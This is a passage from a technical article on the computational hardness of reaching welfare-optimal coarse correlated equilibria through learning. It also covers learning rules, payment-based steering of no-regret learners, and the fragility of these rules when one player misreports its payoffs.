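- welfare within $m^{-c}$ of the best $m^{1-\delta}$-sparse CCE.

So unless P = NP, polynomial-time players cannot always reach a near-optimal equilibrium at this precision in $m^{1-\delta}$ rounds. The limit also applies to methods outside the usual rules of online learning, such as having players update in turn or weighting rounds unequally.

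### Hiding a clique in a game

The proof starts from the problem of finding a large clique, a set of vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other. Fortnow's example on the Computational Complexity blog is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of that size.

Anagnostides and colleagues extend a construction that Gilboa and Zemel used for Nash equilibria. Given a graph and a target size $k$, they build a game in which each player either picks a vertex or guesses which vertex the other player will pick:

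| First player | Second player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| picks $i$ | picks $i$ | $(1+\gamma)/2$ each |
| picks $i$ | picks a neighbour of $i$ | $1/2$ each |
| picks $i$ | guesses $i$ | $-k/2,\ k/2$ |
| guesses $i$ | picks $i$ | $k/2,\ -k/2$ |
| any other combination | | 0 each |

The bonus $\gamma$ is tiny. Welfare is positive only if both players pick vertices, and they must pick the same vertex or neighbours.

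The first case is Nash equilibria. If the graph has a clique of size $k$, both players can pick from it uniformly at random. They always earn at least 1/2 each and match with probability $1/k$, so welfare is $1+\gamma/k$. Guessing would succeed with probability $1/k$ and earn only 1/2.

Conversely, we can find a clique from any equilibrium with this welfare. Neither player can pick any vertex much more often than $1/k$ of the time, or the other would gain by guessing it. Without the bonus, the players could pick from two separate groups of vertices, with every vertex in one group a neighbour of every vertex in the other. To earn the bonus often enough, they must instead spread their choices almost evenly over the same $k$ vertices. These vertices must form a clique, because if two of them were not neighbours, the players would lose far more welfare than the tiny bonus could make up.

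### What extra rounds hide

With $T$ rounds, the players can split the clique into $T$ groups of $k/T$ vertices and use one group per round. They then match with probability $T/k$, which raises welfare to $1+\gamma T/k$. Over all rounds, each player still picks each vertex only $1/k$ of the time, so committing in advance to one guess earns no more than before. (A player who heard its recommendation first would guess the same vertex and gain, so this is not a CE.)

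But we can now recover only a clique of size $k/T$ from an equilibrium with this welfare. The incentive constraints limit the probability that a player picks a given vertex only on average over the rounds, so in a single round that probability can be as high as about $T/k$.

Suppose $k=6$ and $T=2$. In a clique of six vertices, the players use three vertices in one round and the other three in the next, with welfare $1+\gamma/3$. If the graph instead consists of two separate triangles, they can use one triangle per round and achieve the same welfare. We therefore can't tell from this equilibrium whether the graph's largest clique has six vertices or three.

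An algorithm for the best $T$-sparse CCE can be used to find a clique at least $1/(2T)$ times as large as the largest, allowing for rounding. David Zuckerman proved in 2007 that it is NP-hard to guarantee a clique within a factor of $v^{1-\delta}$ of the largest in graphs with $v$ vertices. The game has $m=2v$ actions per player, so finding the best $T$-sparse CCE stays hard for $T$ up to roughly $m^{1-\delta}$.

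With $k$ rounds, we learn nothing about the graph from the equilibrium. In every graph, the players can choose any $k$ vertices, whether or not they are neighbours, and both pick the same vertex in each round. This is a CCE with welfare $1+\gamma$, the highest in the game.

This is consistent with the polynomial-time linear program for two-player games, because any joint distribution over an $m$-by-$m$ table is a mixture of at most $m$ products, one for each row. In each product, the row player plays that row and the column player randomises using the distribution's conditional probabilities given that row. At $T=m$, the sparsity limit therefore no longer rules out any distribution, and the linear program finds the best CCE. The rows may need unequal weights, so players who weight every round equally may need more than $m$ rounds to reproduce the best CCE.

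### A version for any approximation

A second construction in the same paper shows that the problem stays hard even if the players accept much lower welfare, at least for ordinary averages, in which every round has the same weight. It gives each player one extra action, much as Barman and Ligett do. If both players use this action, they are at a Nash equilibrium with tiny payoffs. If the graph has a clique of size $k$, there is also a $T$-sparse CCE that gives each player at least 1/2. If the graph has no clique of size even $k/(8T)$, the poor equilibrium is the only one.

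It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee any positive fraction of the best welfare with $m^{1-\delta}$ equally weighted rounds. The same is true of maximising the worst-off player's payoff, or one particular player's. The argument fails for unequal weights, because putting almost all the weight on the poor equilibrium and a tiny amount on a pair of matching vertices gives a second CCE whatever the graph. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether another construction would avoid this problem.

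### How far the barrier reaches

The theorem applies only to learners that run for fewer than about $m$ rounds, and only at very high precision. For a clique of size ten, the first construction uses a tolerance of about $2.6\times10^{-11}$. A rule whose average regret falls like $1/T$ would need tens of billions of rounds to guarantee that tolerance, even for an arbitrary CCE. On a graph with a hundred vertices, each player has 200 actions, so the theorem no longer applies after about 200 rounds.

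Ordinary learning rules lead players in the stag hunt to hunt hares because each player responds only to its own payoffs. The theorem does not explain this outcome, because it allows average play to be the efficient CCE after enough rounds. Players who know the game could achieve this by solving the linear program and playing its solution.

The result is also about worst-case games. No barrier of this kind can exist in two-player zero-sum games, because linear programming quickly finds a Nash equilibrium, which is 1-sparse, and every outcome has the same welfare.

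Without the welfare requirement, multiplicative weights finds some $\varepsilon$-CCE in about $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Whether players can quickly find a much sparser one is a separate question, which Anagnostides and colleagues describe as open even for $T=2$. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) gives evidence that computing sparse correlated equilibria is intractable in games given by a payoff table.

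Researchers have already proved such barriers for games with several moves, even without a welfare requirement. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (2023) shows that no-regret learning can be more than polynomially slower in game trees than in one-shot games. According to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), finding a sparse CCE is hard in both Markov games and game trees. Its result for CE is stronger and rules out efficient computation for any polynomial limit on the mixture's size.

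### Lower precision and planted cliques

Learners usually aim for a moderate error, such as 0.01. At this precision, NP-hardness is unlikely, because even the best Nash equilibrium takes only quasi-polynomial time to approximate. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore rely on a different assumption, the planted clique conjecture.

We plant a clique by tossing a fair coin for each pair of vertices to decide whether they are neighbours, then choosing $k$ vertices and making them all neighbours of one another. If $k$ is somewhat above $2\log_2 v$, exhaustive search finds the planted clique in time $v^{O(\log v)}$. The conjecture is that no algorithm is much faster when $k$ is a fixed power of $\log v$.

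If this is true, finding a near-optimal $T$-sparse CCE takes time $m^{\Omega(\log m)}$ when $T$ is any fixed power of $\log m$ and the permitted errors shrink like a power of $1/\log m$ that depends on $T$. The same bound holds when both $T$ and the errors are constant. A tiny bonus is no longer enough when the errors are constant, so the proof replaces single guesses with many random bets. Each bet pays a large amount if the other player picks any vertex from a random set, which deters the players from concentrating on a small group of vertices.

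These results do not fully cover ordinary learning. To reach a constant error, multiplicative weights needs a number of rounds that grows with $\log m$, but the theorem covers only a constant number. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that the barrier extends further.

The conjecture had not been refuted as of late 2026. In September, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reported that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for planted cliques much smaller than $\sqrt v$. Several broad families of algorithms provably fail on them. None of the 40 theoretical computer science entries in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which covers results up to 7 October, has planted cliques in its title. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) based an encryption scheme partly on a weaker form of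 the conjecture, which assumes larger cliques and a smaller lower bound on running time. Even this weaker form would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for the two cases above.

Anagnostides and colleagues had hoped to base similar results on the exponential time hypothesis, as others had done for the best Nash equilibrium, but that hypothesis has been refuted. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists lower bounds for finding cliques among the results that depended on it. Losing these bounds does not by itself give a fast algorithm for planted cliques.

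### Where ordinary learning does well

Some learning rules achieve more welfare than the no-regret property guarantees. In 2009, Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos showed that in congestion games, players who use multiplicative weights with small learning rates almost always end up at a pure Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads. A driver's delay is 1 if alone on a road and 2 if they share it. If both always choose by tossing a coin, their total delay averages 3, the worst of any CCE. If they use multiplicative weights with equal learning rates, any initial difference between their odds of choosing the first road grows until they take separate roads, with a total delay of 2. Only drivers who start with exactly the same odds end up tossing coins.

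But a pure equilibrium is not always the best CCE. In the earlier game with a bridge and a side road, every pure equilibrium has welfare 26, while the best CCE has 29.

In other games, learners achieve high welfare because their strategies never converge. Anagnostides and colleagues point out in their paper on optimistic mirror descent that if no-regret learners' strategies converge to a fixed point, that point must be a Nash equilibrium. Independent learners can therefore produce correlation only if their strategies keep changing. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and players each get −6 if they tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random and tie a third of the time, so welfare is −4. Learners' average play instead converges to an even mixture of the six outcomes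 without a tie, where welfare is 0, the highest possible. But players using multiplicative weights would stay at the Nash equilibrium if they started exactly there.

Optimistic mirror descent is a family of no-regret rules that includes the optimistic gradient descent described earlier. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in two-player games, with a suitably small learning rate, either the players come close to a Nash equilibrium at some point, or their average play becomes a CCE in which each player would lose a definite amount by committing to any fixed action. Such an equilibrium is stable, but its welfare may be low. In the stag hunt, for example, a player who deviates loses 0.4 when both hunt hares but only 0.2 when both hunt a stag, which is the outcome with higher welfare.

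Equilibrium selection matters least when all equilibria have high welfare. In the large games that Anagnostides and Sandholm study, such as some auctions with many bidders, the smoothness bound approaches full efficiency, so any no-regret rule achieves nearly the best possible average welfare.

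## Learning rules and incentives designed to reach the best equilibrium

Ordinary learning rules aren't designed to reach any particular equilibrium, but a designer who programs the agents can give them a rule that is. If the agents belong to other people, the designer can offer payments that change what the agents learn.

### Independent choices

Suppose each agent sees only its own past actions and payoffs, and uses them to set a probability for each of its actions in the next round. The agents then draw their actions separately. Given everything that has happened so far, the probability of a profile $a$ in round $t$ is therefore a product:

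$$q^a(t)=p_1^{a_1}(t)\times\cdots\times p_n^{a_n}(t).$$

Therefore, no rule of this kind can make the agents play a correlated distribution at a given moment, so the only CCEs they can play at that moment are Nash equilibria.

Borowski and colleagues illustrate the loss with the variant of Shapley's game mentioned in the first section. With $\kappa$ for the small penalty, its payoffs are:

| | L | M | R |
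|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, −κ | −κ, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, −κ | −κ, 1 |
| **B** | −κ, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, −κ |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time, and each earns $(1-\kappa)/3$. An even lottery over the six profiles with non-zero payoffs raises each player's payoff to $(1-\kappa)/2$. A row player who refuses the lottery and always plays T faces each column a third of the time and earns only $(1-\kappa)/3$. The same holds for every other fixed action, so the lottery is a CCE. It is also efficient, because no profile has welfare above $1-\kappa$.

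The lottery narrowly fails to be a CE, as we saw, and no CE of this game has higher welfare than the Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player considers switching to the next action in the cycle T, M, B, T or L, M, R, L. At each of the six profiles, one player would lose 1 and the other would gain $1+\kappa$, so their total gain would be $\kappa$. At each of the other three, both would lose $\kappa$. By (2), the expected total gain cannot be positive in a CE, so the six profiles have a combined probability of at most 2/3, which they already have in the Nash equilibrium.

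### Taking turns

Agents can still match a correlated distribution over time. Marden gives a learning rule in which each agent uses only its own actions and payoffs. Under this rule, the long-run frequencies of play match an efficient CCE a very high proportion of the time. It works in any finite game with generic payoffs, meaning roughly that the payoffs contain no exact coincidences. A variant does the same for the best CE.

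In the Shapley-type game, according to Borowski and colleagues, the players end up repeating the cycle

$$(\mathrm T,\mathrm L)\to(\mathrm T,\mathrm M)\to(\mathrm M,\mathrm M)\to(\mathrm M,\mathrm R)\to(\mathrm B,\mathrm R)\to(\mathrm B,\mathrm L)\to(\mathrm T,\mathrm L).$$

Each profile occurs once in every six rounds, so average play after each six-round cycle is the efficient CCE. But players who have just seen (T,L) know that (T,M) comes next, so the row player could break the rule in that round by playing M and earn 1 instead of $-\kappa$.

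Earlier rules with the same information requirements had simpler targets. *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems*, by Pradelski and Young, gives a rule that selects the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare in generic games that have a pure equilibrium. The rule by Marden and colleagues selects the action profile with the highest welfare, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In chicken, the target welfare is 6 for Pradelski and Young's rule and 8 for Marden and colleagues' rule, compared with 20/3 for the efficient CCE.

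### A common random signal

Agents need to observe a common signal to correlate their actions within a round. Borowski and colleagues let every agent see the same random number $z$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in each round. The number contains no information about the game and no recommended actions.

Each agent's strategy is a list of at most $\Omega$ actions, where the designer chooses $\Omega$. An agent with a list of length $\omega$ divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $\omega$ equal parts and plays the action for the part that contains $z$. In the Shapley-type game, for example, the row player can use the list (T, M, B) and the column player (L, M, M, R, R, L). They then play each of the six profiles in the cycle above with probability 1/6. Because $z$ is random, nobody can predict which profile comes next.

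The maximum list length $\Omega$ limits which distributions the agents can play. In chicken, lists of up to two actions can produce the traffic light, with welfare 6, but the efficient CCE requires lists of three. Allowing longer lists makes the search harder. With three actions and $\Omega=6$, each player has 1,092 possible lists, so two players have about 1.2 million combinations.

### Moods and phases

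Each agent remembers a baseline strategy and a mood, which is either content or discontent. The rule also uses an experimentation rate $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a constant $c$ larger than the number of agents, and a small payoff margin $\delta$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is not the tolerance of an $\varepsilon$-CCE.) Time is divided into periods of three equally long phases:

1. **Evaluation.** Every agent plays its baseline strategy and records its average payoff.
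2. **Trial.** A content agent usually keeps its baseline, but with probability $\varepsilon^c$ it tries a fixed action chosen at random. A discontent agent tries any of its lists, all with equal probability.
3. **Acceptance.** A content agent that experimented keeps the new action if it earned more than the baseline by at least $\delta$, and otherwise returns to the baseline. A discontent agent plays its trial strategy again.

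The agents then update their moods. A content agent that did not experiment becomes discontent if its payoff in the acceptance phase was more than $\delta$ below its baseline payoff. Otherwise, it becomes discontent with the tiny probability $\varepsilon^{2c}$. A content agent that experimented stays content.

A discontent agent whose average payoff in the acceptance phase was $u$ becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this probability is about 40 per cent for a payoff of 0.8 and 10 per cent for a payoff of 0.5. Whether or not it becomes content, the agent's baseline for the next period is the strategy it used in the acceptance phase.

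### Why high welfare wins

If all $n$ agents are discontent and happen to try strategies with payoffs $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the probability that they all become content is

$$\varepsilon^{1-u_1}\times\cdots\times\varepsilon^{1-u_n}=\varepsilon^{\,n-W},$$

where $W$ is their welfare. The agents never learn each other's payoffs, but multiplying their separate probabilities adds the payoffs up.

In the three-by-three game from the first section, the fair coin toss between the two good outcomes has welfare 1.6, so two discontent agents who try it both accept it with probability $\varepsilon^{0.4}$. The best Nash equilibrium has welfare 1, so they both accept it with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ these probabilities are 16 and 1 per cent, and the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

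How long the agents stay content depends on whether they are playing a CCE. Content agents experiment only with fixed actions, which are the deviations in (1). In a CCE, no such action raises the agent's average payoff, so the agent returns to its baseline in the acceptance phase. The others may have earned less during the experiment, but they compare only the evaluation and acceptance phases, so they stay content. The agents leave a CCE only if two of them experiment in the same period or one becomes discontent spontaneously, and each of these events has probability of order $\varepsilon^{2c}$.

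If the agents are not playing a CCE, one of them can gain by experimenting and will keep the new action. This takes a single experiment, which happens with probability of order $\varepsilon^c$.

The share of time that agents spend on a combination of strategies is roughly proportional to how often they adopt it, divided by how often they leave it:

| Combination of strategies | Order of its long-run share |
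|---|---|
| CCE with welfare $W$ | $\varepsilon^{\,n-W-2c}$ |
| not a CCE, welfare $W$ | $\varepsilon^{\,n-W-c}$ |

For small $\varepsilon$, the combination with the lowest exponent dominates. Welfare is between 0 and $n$, and $c$ is larger than $n$, so every CCE has a lower exponent than every combination that is not a CCE. Among the CCEs, the one with the highest welfare has the lowest exponent.

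Borowski and colleagues prove this using H. Peyton Young's theory of stochastic stability, which identifies the states whose long-run share does not vanish as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. They consider trees of transitions that lead from every other state to a given one. A tree's resistance is the sum of the exponents of $\varepsilon$ along it, and a state is stochastically stable if no other state has a tree with lower resistance than its own lowest-resistance tree. A tree that leads to a CCE omits the transition out of that CCE, which lowers its resistance by $2c$, but includes a transition from universal discontent into the CCE, which adds $n-W$.

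Under the rule by Marden and colleagues, leaving any stable combination takes only one experiment, so welfare alone determines which combination the rule favours. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation has the highest welfare, this rule leads to mutual cooperation, while the later rule by Borowski and colleagues leads to mutual defection, the only CCE. A team with a single owner would therefore prefer the rule by Marden and colleagues here.

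### Conditions of the theorem

The theorem covers finite interdependent games. A game is interdependent if, at every action profile, any group of agents short of all of them can change the payoff of someone outside the group by changing its own actions. If a game lacked this property, a few discontent agents could keep experimenting without ever affecting the content agents' payoffs.

Suppose some combination of the available lists produces a CCE, and set $\delta=\varepsilon$. Then for any probability below 1, such as 0.99, a small enough $\varepsilon$ ensures that the agents play the best such CCE with at least that probability at all sufficiently late times. If no combination produces a CCE, the agents instead play a combination with the highest welfare. In the Shapley-type game with $\Omega=1$, for example, they would settle on one of the six profiles with non-zero payoffs, even though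 none is an equilibrium.

The theorem does not specify how small $\varepsilon$ must be for a particular game, and the agents cannot tell when they have reached the best CCE.

In the journal version, *Learning to Play Efficient Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2018) change "correlated equilibrium" to "coarse correlated equilibrium" in the title and abstract, which matches what they prove. The proof is essentially the same.

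### The simulation

Borowski and colleagues tested the rule on the three-by-three game. For each of four values of $\varepsilon$, they ran it 20 times for 100,000 iterations and measured how much of the second half the agents spent playing the fair coin toss:

| $\varepsilon$ | Time in the efficient CCE |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.015 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 87% |

The theorem predicts this pattern. At $\varepsilon=0.15$, discontent agents are only about three times as likely to accept the coin toss when they try it as they are to accept the best Nash equilibrium. The percentages may slightly understate the rule's success, because some biased coin tosses are also efficient and agents with lists of three or more actions could play them.

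The runs were probably much longer than they appear. The simulation used $\delta=0.14$, for which a phase lasts more than 18,000 rounds and a period more than 55,000. If an iteration were one round, a run would contain fewer than two periods, so an iteration is presumably a whole period. That would make each run more than five billion rounds long, for a game with nine profiles. The simulation did not use smaller values of $\varepsilon$ because convergence becomes too slow to be practical.

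### How long convergence takes

Each phase lasts $1/\delta^{\,nc+1}$ rounds, rounded up. For ten agents, $c$ must be above 10, so with $\delta=0.1$ a single phase lasts more than $10^{101}$ rounds. At a billion rounds per second, the universe is not nearly old enough for one phase to have finished. (One step of the proof uses the exponent $nc+2$, which would make each phase ten times longer still. Both exponents also appear in the journal version.)

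Most of this length is unnecessary. The phases have to be long enough for average payoffs to be accurate, but the proof bounds the error with Chebyshev's inequality, which is crude. Because the payoffs within a phase are independent draws between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the same accuracy (an error of at most 0.1, except with probability $10^{-100}$) after about 11,500 rounds.

The rule would still be far too slow. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability that ten agents leave a mediocre CCE is below $10^{-18}$ per period. After leaving, they have to find something better by random search. If each agent has five actions and uses lists of up to two actions, there are about $6\times10^{14}$ combinations to search.

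### Why this does not contradict NP-hardness

Finding the efficient CCE of a succinct game is NP-hard in general, but this rule, like exhaustive search, eventually finds it. The two results are consistent because NP-hardness limits how quickly an algorithm can find the answer, and the theorem puts no bound on how long the rule takes.

The hardness results imply that no such rule can always be fast. A computer given a short description of the game could simulate all the agents and their random signal. If the agents always reached the best CCE in polynomial time, the simulation would be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

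Requiring interdependence does not avoid this problem. We can make the satisfiability game interdependent by adding to each player's payoff a term that depends only on the other players' actions. This leaves every gain from deviating unchanged, so the game has the same CCEs. If the added terms are small enough, we can still tell from the best CCE's welfare whether the formula is satisfiable.

### A fast rule for sharing channels

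A rule for one particular kind of game can be much faster. In the channel game described earlier, Cigler and Faltings let $N$ devices observe a random integer between 0 and $K-1$ before each time slot. Every device keeps a table that gives a channel for each integer, or tells it to stay silent, and it starts with random channels. It then updates the entry for the current integer:

- If it transmits successfully, it keeps the entry.
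- If it collides with another device, it changes the entry to "silent" with probability $p$.
- If it is silent, it monitors a random channel, and takes that channel in future if it was free.

For each integer, the devices eventually reach an arrangement in which every channel has exactly one user. With $C$ channels, the expected number of slots until this holds for every integer is at most of order

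$$\frac{K^2C}{1-p}\Big[C+\frac{\log N}{p}\Big].$$

In simulations with 64 devices and 64 integers, the average was below 25,000 slots for every number of channels from 1 to 64.

The rule is fast because every arrangement with one user per channel has the highest possible welfare, so the game has no poor equilibria of this kind to avoid. A device can detect from its own success or failure whether its entry needs to change, so the devices can skip the comparison of total payoffs that makes the general rule slow. The result is also an exact CE, because the devices play a pure Nash equilibrium for each integer.

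More integers make the outcome fairer, because a device that is silent for one integer may transmit for another. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when every device gets the same amount. Here it equals $CK/(CK+N-C)$. For ten devices and two channels, the index rises from 0.2 with one integer to 0.83 with twenty.

### Agents that don't follow the rule

All these rules assume that every agent follows them. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine what happens when one agent does not, using the rule by Marden and colleagues as a test case. If one agent acts at random, perhaps because of a fault, the others stay discontent and never settle. If one agent in a prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, the other learns to defect. Shah and Marden prove that no rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs can avoid such failures in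 every interdependent game.

An agent can also gain by cheating. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. Suppose one player runs the rule as though its payoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. Apparent welfare is then highest, at 0.9, when that player alone defects. The rule leads to this outcome, and the cheater gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. The other player cannot detect the cheating because it sees only its own payoffs. Shah and Marden use this trick to prove that every rule of this kind that maximises welfare gives some player in some game a reason to switch to another rule.

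Their theorems are about the best action profile, but the same trick works against the rule for CCEs. In chicken, the row driver gains as much by doubling its own payoffs when it runs the rule as by reporting doubled payoffs to a central computer.

### Paying learners to change equilibrium

If agents choose their own learning rules, a mediator can change their payoffs instead. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) assume only that the players have low regret, counting the mediator's payments. The mediator knows the game and a bound on the players' regret, observes their actions, and can pay but not fine them.

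Suppose the target is a pure Nash equilibrium. In each round, the mediator pays a small bonus $\alpha$ to every player who plays its part of the target, and another 1 if somebody else does not. In the stag hunt from the previous sections, with $\alpha=0.1$, a hunter then faces these totals:

| Other hunter's choice | Hunting a stag | Hunting hares |
|---|---|---|
| stag | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.8 |
| hares | 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2 | 0.5 |

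Hunting a stag is now better whatever the other hunter does, so no-regret learners come to choose it nearly all the time. Once both do, the large payments stop and the mediator pays only the bonus.

The bonus can be smaller if the game lasts longer. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like $T^{-1/4}$. With two players whose regret is at most $\sqrt T$, the upper bound on each of these quantities is about 0.06 after a hundred million rounds.

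The total payment must still grow with $T$. The players could keep returning to a bad equilibrium whenever the payments don't give anybody a reason to leave it. Each time the mediator gives a player a reason to leave, it has to pay at least some fixed amount, so a fixed budget runs out after a limited number of rounds. The players' regret over those rounds is small enough that they still count as no-regret learners.

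To reach a correlated target, the mediator also gives advice. Following the advice is then a pure equilibrium of a larger game, and the same payments work. Zhang and colleagues prove that advice is necessary even to reach some mixed Nash equilibria.

However, players hear the advice before they act, so vanishing payments can support a CE but not every CCE. In the three-by-three game, one of the players would gain 0.25 by disobeying after each coin toss, so the mediator would have to keep paying 0.25 per round to raise welfare from 1 to 1.6. These payments are unnecessary for an agent bound in advance to a list of actions.

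The method also works for games with several moves, but it is slower if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make. In that case the guarantee is $T^{-1/8}$, and the largest payment in a single round must grow with $T$. If the mediator sees complete strategies, it can compute the best equilibrium while steering players towards it, with a guarantee of $T^{-1/6}$.

### Steering without knowing the payoffs

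*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) drops the assumption that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. The mediator knows the rules of the game and its own objective, and sees only the outcome of each round. It first offers payments and observes the players' choices to learn how much they prefer one action to another. It then computes the best equilibrium for these estimates and steers the players towards it. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and average payments shrink like $T^{-1/8}$. The target is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), so this method also does not reach every CCE.

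The learning stage takes many rounds in large games. To estimate payoffs within an error $\eta$ in a one-shot game with $M$ action profiles, the mediator needs on the order of $Mn^3/\eta^2$ rounds. For the ten robots with five actions each and $\eta=0.1$, this is about $10^{12}$ rounds, ignoring constant factors. An earlier method's bound grew with the fifth power of $M$. A known lower bound grows almost in proportion to $M$, so in general no method can avoid needing many rounds when $M$ is large.

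Yorulmaz and Başar also assume that the mediator can label each round with a context, and that players learn separately in each context, resuming where they left off when the mediator returns to an earlier one. Such separate learning is plausible for software that the designer can inspect, but people may carry lessons from one context to another.

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) designs the game so that no equilibrium has to be selected. Agents report what they know to a mechanism, which chooses an outcome and may impose transfers. Every CE of the mechanism gives the desired outcome and requires no transfers, so it does not matter which one the agents learn.

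The approaches that work with a given game differ in what they require:

| Approach | What each agent observes | What the designer or mediator needs | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marden | its own actions and payoffs | control over every agent's rule | finite games with generic payoffs |
| Borowski and colleagues | the same, plus a common random number | control over every agent's rule, and an upper limit on the number of agents | finite interdependent games |
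| Cigler and Faltings | a common random integer, its own success, and whether one channel is free | control over every device's rule | channel sharing |
| Zhang and colleagues | enough to keep regret low, plus any advice | the full game, a regret bound, the players' actions, and money | finite games, for targets that players accept after hearing advice |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | the same, plus a context | the rules of the game, the outcomes, and money | finite games, for the best EFCE |
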